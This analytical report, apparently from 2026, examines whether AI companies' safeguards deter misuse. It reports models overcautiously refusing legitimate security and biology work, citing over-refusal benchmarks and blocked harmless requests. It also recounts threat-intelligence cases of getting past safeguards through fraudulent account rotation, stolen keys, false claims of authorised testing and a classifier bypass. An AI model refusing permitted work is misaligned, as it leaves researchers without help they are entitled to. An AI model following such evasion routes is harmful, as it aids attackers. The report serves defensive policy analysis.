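Many threat actors put up with refusals, bans and false identities, which they would have little reason to do if other models were just as good and just as convenient. The life-sciences platform already had a way to get its most sensitive requests answered elsewhere, but it went to considerable trouble to regain access to Claude. According to the Google Threat Intelligence Group, UNC795, a hacking group based in China, used Gemini several days a week to fix its code and do research, even though Gemini refused its attempts to create forbidden capabilities. Google reported in May 2026 that others had tried to automate the registration of premium accounts.

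The cases of the Malian platform and the Chinese air-defence software are more informative, because the builders of both had a private model available and still chose Claude for the engineering. This is good evidence that Claude was better at long programming projects than any model they could run themselves. Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, which suggests the same, though it also wanted the answers as training data.

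The Chinese police case supports a different explanation. According to the user's reports, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own machines, though OpenAI could not confirm this. If they had, those models could surely have edited a status report. The user still took the reports to ChatGPT, and so revealed the campaign against Takaichi and many others to OpenAI. The user seems more likely to have chosen ChatGPT out of convenience or habit than because the Chinese models were not capable enough.

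Price matters too, because a stolen key gives free access to a leading model, while a private model needs hardware that someone has to pay for. Reputation may also play a part. The fraudulent reseller GTG-50021 passed off something else as Claude, and Anthropic does not say whether any customers noticed.

A larger problem with this evidence is that AI companies see the actors who return but mostly don't see those who leave for good. In its May report, Google described a group of criminals who planned to attack many organisations at once through a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google has high confidence that they used AI to find and exploit the flaw, partly because their code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It does not believe the model was Gemini and doesn't name another. Google found this case by studying the criminals' code. If they had used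 a private model and cleaned up the code, there might have been no sign that AI was involved.

The number of actors who came back is therefore good evidence that commercial models were worth some trouble, especially for programming. It is much weaker evidence of how many others had found a good enough substitute. Some of those who came back had also found one, at least for part of their work.

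## What happened where safeguards were stronger

The threat reports contain no test in which the same people tried the same task on two models that differed only in their safeguards. However, Anthropic has offered models with very different safeguards at the same time, and its September 2026 report describes what some people did when one model was much harder to misuse than the others.

That model is Claude Fable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released one underlying model in two versions on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's other models, from strongest to weakest, are Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, the system sends the request to an Opus model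 instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

The comparison is rough because the model with the strongest safeguards is also newer and more capable than the others, and Anthropic limited how much subscribers could use it. Someone who uses an older model may be avoiding the safeguards, saving money or staying with a model that already works for them.

### Zhipu gives up on Fable

Zhipu, a Chinese company that trades abroad as Z.ai, was copying Claude's abilities. Over ten days in June 2026, it put 770,609 exchanges through a program that used Claude to clean up Claude's reasoning for training data. It rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts to get around Anthropic's restrictions.

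Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu also tried to acquire American models' hacking skills. Its researchers built capture-the-flag exercises from public collections of software flaws and needed a strong model to solve them. They first tried Fable, but according to Anthropic, its cyber safeguards degraded these attempts until the researchers gave up. Zhipu employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The other company's model solved the exercises, and Opus 4.6 mainly graded its answers.

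The fallback probably made Fable a poor target. Each time a classifier fired, Zhipu would have received an answer from Opus, which it could get without using Fable. The choice of Opus 4.6 also fits Anthropic's account. Newer Opus models were available, but Anthropic's scheme for relaxing cyber safeguards for vetted professionals covered only Opus 4.7 and later. This suggests that 4.6 did not have the same blocks.

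Other things may have contributed. Anthropic strengthened its separate classifiers against distillation when it launched Fable, and it withdrew Fable altogether for almost three weeks in June. The reason the employees gave makes these explanations less likely, but Anthropic has not published their words or said how many attempts they made. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its best model is hard to copy.

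Zhipu had skilled staff, money and hundreds of accounts, so this is evidence that a safeguard can deter a capable organisation. It is weaker evidence that Zhipu could not have got through. Its researchers had another leading model available, so it made sense to stop once Fable became more trouble than the alternative. They might have tried much harder if every leading model had been as well protected. The safeguard protected Fable's hacking capabilities, but Zhipu still had a strong model to learn from.

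### A bird-flu researcher on weaker models

In May 2026 Anthropic found a researcher using Claude to plan work on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. The research could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early if it arose naturally, but it could also help someone create one. The researcher worked at a credible institution in a region where Anthropic does not offer its models, and connected through a rented server in the United States. They exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

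All of them went to Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired that model, to Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says this was because the classifiers on its stronger models block such work. It judges that the researcher got limited uplift, much less than a stronger model would have given, and that this was mostly clerical help with analysing data and with thinking up and designing studies. Designing a study sounds like more than clerical work, so Anthropic may be slightly understating the help. But neither model could do biology at an expert's level, so it is plausible that an expert gained little.

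This case is less clear than Zhipu's because Anthropic does not describe any request that a stronger model blocked, or report the researcher's reasons for moving to Haiku. The move is suggestive, since someone who only wanted the best replacement for Sonnet 4 would have chosen a newer Sonnet or an Opus, but someone trying to save money might also have chosen Haiku. The researcher may also have used other companies' models, which Anthropic would not have seen.

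If Anthropic is right about the cause, its safeguards did more good here than against Zhipu, because the researcher ended up with a much weaker model. The life-sciences platform's customers, by contrast, had a competitor's model ready for the requests that Claude refused.

### No malicious hacking found on Fable or Mythos

The hackers in Anthropic's September report, who include state spies, extortionists and a hacktivist, all used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos and saw no attempt to distil Mythos.

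Fable was publicly available for only a small part of the period the report covers, which ended in August 2026. It was released on 9 June, became unavailable on 12 June and returned on 1 July, for a total of about 65 days by the end of August.

If hacking cases serious enough for the report began on Fable at random, once every 30 days on average (an invented rate), the chance of no case in 65 days would be about 11%. If Anthropic also needed a month to discover each case, it could have reported only those that began in the first 34 days, and the chance of finding none would rise to about 32%. A month's delay is plausible, given that the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. Finding nothing in 65 days is therefore only modest evidence that the safeguards worked.

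Mythos had been available in some form for longer, but to very few people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the access programme began with about 50 participants, including Microsoft and Nvidia, and added 150 organisations in June. To use the model, a hacker would have had to work for one of these organisations or break into one. Given such limited access, the absence of misuse is unsurprising, regardless of which requests the model would have refused.

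Outsiders got past one of Fable's safeguards almost immediately. By 12 June, researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

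Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Several, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model tested, even Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not exposed any of the new model's distinctive abilities. It trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

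The Amazon case also suggests a simpler reason for the lack of hacking on Fable, which is that hackers may not have needed it. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates had done very well with Anthropic's less guarded models, so there was little reason to struggle with a model that kept routing requests to Opus.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic missed some misuse. A hacker whose requests look harmless to a classifier leaves fewer warnings for investigators, though Anthropic also analyses patterns of use afterwards. Anthropic has not published how many malicious requests Fable blocked. That number would help to separate these explanations, since a large one would mean that hackers had tried and failed, and a small one that they had mostly stayed away.

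### Research the classifiers let through

The customer who drafted an orthopoxvirus grant application through a reseller used Opus 5, a much stronger model than the one the bird-flu researcher had. Opus 5 supplied everything from the central hypothesis to the contingency plans. The classifiers did not block the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or enhance the virus's ability to evade the immune system.

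The applicant and the bird-flu researcher were both apparently working scientists, and both had got around Anthropic's rules on location. They differed mainly in which side of the classifier's boundary their research fell on. The applicant needed no special skill at evading safeguards to get the better model.

Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins. One used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules and software for improving them, saying the goal was to find painkillers and other medicines. The software could also have produced harmful compounds. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The biological classifier, aimed at novices and known weapons, hardly interfered with either project. Anthropic banned both accounts in May 2026 for breaking its rules on location. The company does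 not claim that any of these scientists intended harm.

In one 30-day period, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

The biological cases and Zhipu's retreat are still evidence that safeguards can stop more than beginners. Zhipu's researchers and the bird-flu scientist were skilled, and by the company's own account, neither could get Anthropic's best models to do the work they wanted. But these are two cases from two heavily guarded fields, and Anthropic judged the results itself and chose which cases to publish. The cases of the venom and toxin researchers show that the protection ends just outside those fields.

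### What a wider block costs

Anthropic could block more of this research by broadening its classifiers. It already blocks some requests that it considers probably harmless, as what it calls a safety margin. The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier would otherwise misjudge. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that shifts the classifier's boundary only slightly will unblock material in the margin but not the dangerous material beyond it.

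The price is that more honest users get blocked. Imagine a million requests, of which 100 are harmful:

- A narrow classifier stops 90 of the harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones.
- A broader classifier stops 99 of the harmful requests and 50,000 harmless ones.

Stopping the last nine harmful requests also means blocking 49,000 more harmless ones, or more than 5,000 for each harmful request stopped. That might be reasonable if the nine could help start a pandemic, but not if they were for phishing emails.

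On 2 June 2026, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-class models widely. A week later, it released Fable with a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. The classifier it added after the Amazon report flags harmless requests even more often during routine programming.

*Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes the company's early data, which showed that over 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. An average over all users is a poor measure of how the safeguards affected specialists. Valentina Palmiotti, a well-known security researcher at IBM, complained that Fable rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post (The Context, 2026).

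According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. After an update in August, Fable blocked about 85% fewer biology questions in testing. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, so most of the questions blocked before the update must have been harmless by the company's own standards. Many were about ordinary matters such as symptoms and laboratory results. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists still could not use Fable for research.

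Some safeguards were hidden from the people they affected. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised for its handling of limits on using Fable to develop other advanced AI models, and agreed to make those limits visible. An honest user who runs into a hidden limit may waste time on poor answers without knowing why.

Researchers outside the AI companies have measured how often safeguards hinder legitimate security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. For 12.2% of the requests, the three models tested, all from 2024, refused or gave an evasive or watered-down answer. The rate was 43.8% for requests about strengthening a system's defences and 34.3% for those about analysing malware. The models refused no requests about reading activity logs. Words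 such as "exploit" and "payload" raised the rate from 11.2% to 30.5%.

Models refused students who said they were authorised 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the others. These students may have been asking for riskier things, but the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed the claims and kept the tasks. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. The hacker who invented a contest to get help from Gemini had more success than many students in a real one, although they were using different models.

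These models are now old, but two biology studies found large differences among the models of 2026. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three requests, with each set describing the same kind of protein-design task for a harmless, a borderline and a dual-use target. The models refused from 0.1% to 94.6% of the requests, and Anthropic's service had by far the strongest tendency to refuse.

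A high refusal rate did not always mean better judgement. Weidener and colleagues scored the models with a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of risky requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model scores zero on this test if it refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusals. Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests, so on this test the stricter safeguards made the model perform worse and brought no benefit. The test can't show whether those safeguards stopped any real threat actors, and even its dual-use requests were plausible as research.

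*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, most of them with two sets of agent software, on 61 routine tasks from published research and 46 invented tasks that hid a hazard in attached data. Depending on the model and software, the systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often, probably because those contained more alarming words.

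Systems that refused more of the tasks with hidden hazards also refused more of the routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91. The stricter systems mostly seem to have refused more of everything, without being much better at telling the two kinds of task apart. Most of the refusals came from filters that acted before the model had examined the data. For example, a filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model itself declined only 4%. When the researchers asked the models to judge whether a task was safe, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught slightly more of the hidden hazards, but the filters had left few examples to base this result on.

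Neither study included Fable. *BioTIER*, another benchmark from 2026, argues for narrowly targeted refusals instead of broad blocks on biology. That would help most scientists, but a narrow category based on stated aims would let the orthopoxvirus application through, as Anthropic's did.

### Looser safeguards for vetted users

AI companies can avoid choosing one boundary for everybody by checking who some users are and giving them looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered security professionals three levels of access since October 2026:

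| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

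Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details, and those seeking the higher levels also need background checks and evidence of their work, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level with the US government. It forbids some activities at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. By default, it keeps members' conversations to look for misuse, which deals with one of the weaknesses that the life-sciences platform exploited.

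Anthropic and OpenAI have similar schemes for biologists. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with more permissive biological safeguards. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

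In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a three-tier system modelled on banks' checks against money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their scientists, and AI companies would rely more on checking and monitoring users than on inspecting content. They argue mainly that a filter cannot recognise a new threat because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological molecule will do. Anthropic's venom and toxin cases led it to favour vetting too.

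One objection to vetting is that it establishes who people are but not what they will do with the answers. The bird-flu researcher had a credible institution too. Scientists may not even know the purpose of their own work. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, would have vouched for its thousands of researchers, most of whom, according to Anthropic, thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

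A genuine history of reporting security flaws doesn't prove good intentions. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to companies that the affiliate had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic invites people who earn such rewards, among others, to apply for Defense Access, though that level doesn't permit developing exploits.

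Honest people can fail to qualify for access or still face restrictions after approval. An independent researcher who develops exploits cannot get Red Team Access as an individual, and a small testing firm may need to have been registered for a year and employ two certified testers. High demand has pushed reviews for that level beyond the two-week target. Approved users may still meet refusals, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. These burdens fall hardest on people without an employer to handle the paperwork, although lacking an employer is a poor indicator of skill or intent.

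Vetted accounts are also more attractive to thieves, because a stolen one comes with looser safeguards. Anthropic already makes organisations with Defense Access replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys at that level. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen key for three weeks. A seven-day limit would have cut that to about a week, unless they could also steal the replacement.

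## How skilled the users who got through were

If safeguards mainly filter out low-sophistication actors, few unskilled users should get through, and skilled users should get through with little effort. Either can be true without the other. A safeguard that stopped nearly everyone would meet only the first condition, and one that stopped nobody would meet only the second.

Writers who would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict access to AI come close to making this claim, though they write more about delaying adversaries and the public's loss of access than about skill. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the scarce material that makes nuclear weapons hard to build. The main techniques for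 building models are well known, and adversaries, especially states, can match the best models within months. Restrictions would therefore delay a capable adversary by a few months at most, while the public could lose access to useful tools.

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They had already recommended this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline. Software companies responded with better browsers, testing and updates, and nobody restricted access to computers. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on safeguards stopping unskilled attackers.

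In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives a reason to expect that safeguards will hold back novices only for a time. The best models are always expensive to build, but the cost of building one with a given ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer. She supports modest efforts to lengthen it but wants governments to use it to prepare infrastructure companies and improve disease monitoring.

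Neither essay offers evidence about who gets past safeguards today, but Anthropic's cases do. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026), Anthropic concludes from these cases that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. This contradicts the first part of the claim.

### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

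The largest body of evidence about skill comes from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026. They included only accounts with enough detail to show which techniques the user wanted help with, so the study probably leaves out many people who gave up after Claude refused them at once.

Matching a summary of each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' methods, produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. About two-thirds of the users wanted help writing malware. Only 54 used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one system to another inside a victim's network.

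The median number of techniques per user was 16 in both halves of the year. Guru and colleagues write that five years ago such a range might have suggested a well-funded and experienced group. Anthropic's shorter account of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), adds that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. The number of techniques therefore hardly separates beginners from experts any more, although asking for help with a technique doesn't mean that the technique worked.

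Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up three things:

- the threat posed by the user
- how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted to do
- the harm that the user did or could have done

Traditional measures of security risk multiply their parts, so a zero in any part makes the whole score zero. Adding the parts keeps such cases visible. For example, Anthropic would want to know if a beginner playing with a coding agent accidentally produced a program that spreads from computer to computer, even though the beginner meant no harm. It would also want to know about a criminal who has working malware but no known victims. A high score therefore marks a case that deserves attention, whether or not anyone was harmed.

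The share of users at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Requests also shifted slightly from preparing attacks to working inside a victim's network. Searching for accounts inside the network became 8.9% more common, for example, while phishing became 8.6% less common. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards riskier activities without having to become more skilled themselves.

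They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. For it to explain the whole rise, the true share must have been 56% all along, and Anthropic must have become about two and a half times as likely to find a higher-risk user while its chance of finding a low-risk one stayed the same.

An estimate of each user's technical sophistication forms part of the score. To find out whether skill predicted risk, Guru and colleagues took that estimate out and compared it with what remained. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other:

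r² = 0.28² ≈ 0.08

Differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more skilled of two randomly chosen users will have the higher score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if skill made no difference. Whether a user asked for help with lateral movement was a better guide to their score. The 54 users who did had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users.

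The low correlation describes only people who had used Claude enough for Anthropic to analyse what they did, and it doesn't measure how often beginners and experts fail to get any help.

The estimates of skill are also uncertain, because Anthropic makes them from conversations in which Claude may have written most of the code. Errors in these estimates make the measured correlation weaker than the true one. If only half of the variation in the estimates reflected real differences in skill, and the rest of the score were exact, the true correlation would be about 0.4, which is still modest.

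The figure is consistent with skilled hackers doing more damage than beginners. The score also counts how much Claude helped, and a beginner may need more help than an expert. Skill could therefore raise the damage part of the score while lowering the part for Claude's help, and the two effects would partly cancel out.

### What Verizon made of the same data

The *2026 DBIR*, an annual review of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon, uses the first 11 months of Anthropic's data, which cover 793 users. Fewer than 1% of them were in the two highest risk categories, so the rise in risk that Anthropic reports was mostly from low to medium.

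Verizon describes the risk rating differently from Anthropic, listing signals such as how many times a user set off Anthropic's detection systems, the user's technical sophistication, and whether the user used a chatbot or a coding tool. If the published score also counts detections, improvements in those systems would raise the scores of people whose behaviour had not changed. Better detection could then explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%.

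Verizon counted how many known malicious or security-testing programs already used each technique, to see whether people were using AI for anything unusual. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known program or none. Most users were therefore asking Claude for things that existing software could already do. This saves an expert time, but it may give a beginner a new ability, because Claude can adapt a known method to a particular target and explain what went wrong. Verizon similarly concludes that AI mainly helps attackers carry out familiar techniques and lets less skilled attackers use more of them.

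More help from AI doesn't necessarily mean more successful attacks. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted methods of getting into a victim's systems, but its share of the breaches in Verizon's own records has barely changed in recent years. Verizon suggests that AI may help inexperienced groups write decent English without fooling more recipients. Verizon's records are a useful check on Anthropic's figures because they cover actual breaches rather than requests to a model. However, they don't cover scams against private individuals, where better writing may have helped more.

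### Users with little skill of their own

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes some of the clearest cases of low skill. One was GTG-5004, a British-based seller of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January 2025, at prices from $400 to $1,200, but seemed unable to write the encryption, or hide the program from security software, without Claude. Anthropic considers the product capable but names no victims and gives no sales figures.

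Anthropic found a similar dependence among North Koreans who take remote programming jobs under false identities to earn money for the state. Some of them asked very basic questions about the code they were supposed to be working on. They still passed interviews and kept their jobs, including at Fortune 500 companies, according to public reporting. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could send out, so Claude probably increased their numbers as well as their ability. Claude had little reason to refuse them, because most of their requests were about building the visible parts of websites and apps, and such requests look the same whoever makes them.

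The skill of the extortionist GTG-2002 is harder to judge. This Claude Code user may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude searched for vulnerable systems, collected login details, helped decide which data to take and used the victims' financial records to work out how much ransom to demand. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, but Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

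Anthropic compares the operator's impact with that of a whole criminal team, so Claude mainly increased the scale of what the operator could do. The operator had given Claude a file of standing instructions, with detailed attack methods and a false claim that the work was authorised security testing. Somebody who could write those instructions probably knew more about hacking than the ransomware seller did.

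Amazon has better evidence of an attacker's skill because it found the attacker's own notes on what had failed. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal or small group that broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker got in by guessing weak passwords on login pages exposed to the internet, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. From there, the attacker got into several organisations' internal networks and copied complete databases of login details.

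Amazon rates the attacker's skill as low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plan attacks, and Amazon believes an operation of this scale would once have required a larger and more skilled team. But the attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated methods. When a target had installed its updates or closed the connection the attack needed, the attacker couldn't find another way in and moved on to a different target. The attacker also left attack plans and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server, which is why Amazon knows so much about the case.

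AWS's account is good evidence that somebody with limited skill got extensive help from commercial models, although it doesn't name the AI services or report any refusals. It also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, because ordinary security measures stopped many of the attacks that the AI companies' safeguards had failed to prevent.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic presents the hacktivist GTG-50029 as an example of AI turning low-level activists into a serious threat. In the spring of 2026, this French-speaking person single-handedly targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14 of them. They took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases, including lists of party donors and members. About 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform included people's political opinions.

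The hacktivist also built a search engine for exposing people, filled it with tens of millions of rows of stolen personal data, and published it on the dark web. Anyone who found it could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. Anthropic says AI enabled one person to do all this.

It is less clear that the hacktivist had little skill. With Claude's help, they successfully exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, on at least four sites. They also had a purpose-built program for finding exposed API keys and rotating between them. Anthropic doesn't describe what the hacktivist could do without Claude, so "low-level" may describe hacktivists in general better than it describes this one.

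In most cases where AI did much of the work, the user's skill is similarly hard to judge. A sophisticated program used to be good evidence of a skilled programmer, but Anthropic now warns investigators against assuming this. More reliable evidence comes from what users ask the AI, as with the North Korean workers, or from what they do when a plan fails, as with the attacker Amazon investigated.

### Skilled groups that used the same models

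GTG-20006 was a skilled group. Anthropic considers its methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage, and with public reporting that links it to Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and companies that make drones or drone parts. The group copied mail from at least eight organisations in one campaign and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

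AI mainly made GTG-20006 faster. The group had a large collection of malware and phishing tools, and its AI agents checked whether security products could recognise them. When a product recognised a tool, the agents changed and rebuilt the tool until it went undetected. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. Security companies normally make spying harder by learning to recognise spies' tools, which forces spies to build new ones. Anthropic says a capable group could now, at least in theory, replace its tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them.

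The members of GTG-10007, who included two undergraduates, had skills somewhere between those of beginners and professional spies. One of the students was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations. It took student data from an education company, reached a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

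AI helped the group most in finding software flaws. Its AI agents examined the software inside network devices around the clock, wrote code to exploit possible weaknesses and tested it on copies of the products. In one month, they found more than a dozen possible flaws unknown to the manufacturers. Some may not have been real, but the group confirmed in its own lab several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Such research used to require specialists, who are scarce even in well-funded organisations.

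When a defence worked, the attacker Amazon investigated moved on to an easier target, while the Russian group GTG-20006 had built a system to change its malware and try again. This was the biggest difference between them. AI has therefore narrowed the gap between skilled and unskilled attackers more in how many victims they can reach than in what they can do to a well-protected victim. This comparison rests on two investigations by different companies, but it fits Verizon's finding that AI mostly helps with familiar techniques. CyberScoop's summary therefore goes too far, at least for attacks on organisations that keep their systems up to date.

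### Do few unskilled users get through?

The ransomware seller, the North Korean workers and probably the attacker in Amazon's case got a lot of help from commercial models despite their limited skill. These cases count against the first part of the claim, but they do not show how many others the safeguards stopped.

Even if a large proportion of those who got through were unskilled, the safeguards could still have stopped a much larger share of unskilled people than of skilled ones. Suppose that 10,000 unskilled and 100 skilled people try to misuse a model, and that the safeguards stop 95% of the unskilled but only 10% of the skilled. Then 500 unskilled and 90 skilled people get through, so about 85% of those who get through are unskilled.

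"Few" can also mean a small number or a small share, and the difference matters when each person can do so much. Even a safeguard that stops 95% of unskilled users may not be enough if one of the remaining 5% can break into 600 firewalls in under six weeks. In the case Amazon reported, the victims' weak passwords contributed as much to the break-ins as the AI did.

### Do skilled users get through at little cost?

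GTG-20006 seems to fit the second part of the claim, since Anthropic does not mention any refusals that slowed it down. A Chinese group in Anthropic's August 2025 report also seems to fit. The group had broad technical expertise and used Claude throughout a nine-month campaign in Vietnam, in which it appears to have broken into major telecoms companies and government databases. Anthropic found it through a one-off search for threat actors after its routine detection systems missed it.

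But other skilled groups failed or gave up. In October 2024 a North Korean group that tricks software developers with fake job offers created four Claude accounts. It used internet addresses and domains that security companies had already linked to it, and Anthropic's automated systems banned two of the accounts immediately. The group then abandoned the other two without sending any requests. Zhipu's researchers gave up on Fable, and GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen times to reach an unreleased model and failed.

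The North Korean group may not have needed Claude. According to outside researchers, the group went on to compromise more than 140 victims and develop new malware. The ban kept the group off Claude with almost no effort from Anthropic, but there is little sign that it hindered the attacks.

Skilled users may also face consequences after getting through. Spies depend on secrecy, and GTG-20006 revealed its targets, tools and working methods to an American company, which shared intelligence with governments and published the names of its malware. The group would have to replace some of those tools, though its agents could do much of that work. A criminal who wants one quick ransom has less to lose from being found out later. A spy agency may therefore lose little by getting past a refusal but much more by using the model for months. Such groups still do it, which suggests that they think the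 help is worth the risk or that they underestimate the risk.

### Persistence, access and money

Getting past a safeguard may take no hacking skill, as the made-up hacking contest showed. Other things about a user may matter more.

The ransomware seller improved the product by persistently directing Claude, moving from basic encryption to more advanced ways of reaching victims. The North Korean group was more skilled and had state support, but gave up after two bans. Persistence mostly reflects how much someone wants a particular model, so it may depend more on the available alternatives than on the person.

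Access explains more in the case of GTG-50029, whose month-long campaign ran on stolen keys. Finding the keys took some technical ability, but a less able person could have bought them. For the North Korean programmers, neither persistence nor unusual access seems to have mattered, because they asked for ordinary programming help.

Money matters most for large-scale activity, such as copying a model's abilities through thousands of accounts. The attacker in Amazon's case needed only ordinary commercial AI services, and nothing suggests that their cost was an obstacle. Money can also replace skill altogether. GTG-5004's customers could buy working ransomware from $400 without using Claude themselves, so no refusal or ban would have affected them directly.

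## What banned accounts can and cannot show

An account appears in a threat report only after its owner has tried to misuse a model, got far enough to leave evidence and attracted an investigator's attention. Many people never meet all three conditions, so the reports don't cover them.

Some groups never try American AI services, because they already have tools that work or don't want an American company reading their plans. Others try, meet a few refusals and give up. Their short conversations look much like those of honest users who met the same refusals, and the 832-account study excluded accounts with so little detail.

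Other attackers succeed without being noticed. Mandiant investigated a program called QUIETVAULT, which stole login tokens by giving instructions to an AI tool on the victim's computer. If that tool used a commercial model, the model's developer would have received the requests from the victim's account. People who run open-weight models privately don't appear in any developer's records, whether they succeed or fail.

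These gaps distort the record in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other companies to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so Anthropic's figures probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing. But the record also leaves out people who gave up, so it understates how many beginners the safeguards stop.

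### Two worlds with the same bans

For users of a given skill level, the number of bans depends on three other numbers:

banned = tried × (1 − share stopped early) × share detected

The share detected is the share of those who got through. Outsiders don't know any of the three numbers on the right, and very different combinations produce the same number of bans. Here are two invented worlds:

| | Tried | Stopped early | Got through | Banned | Never detected |
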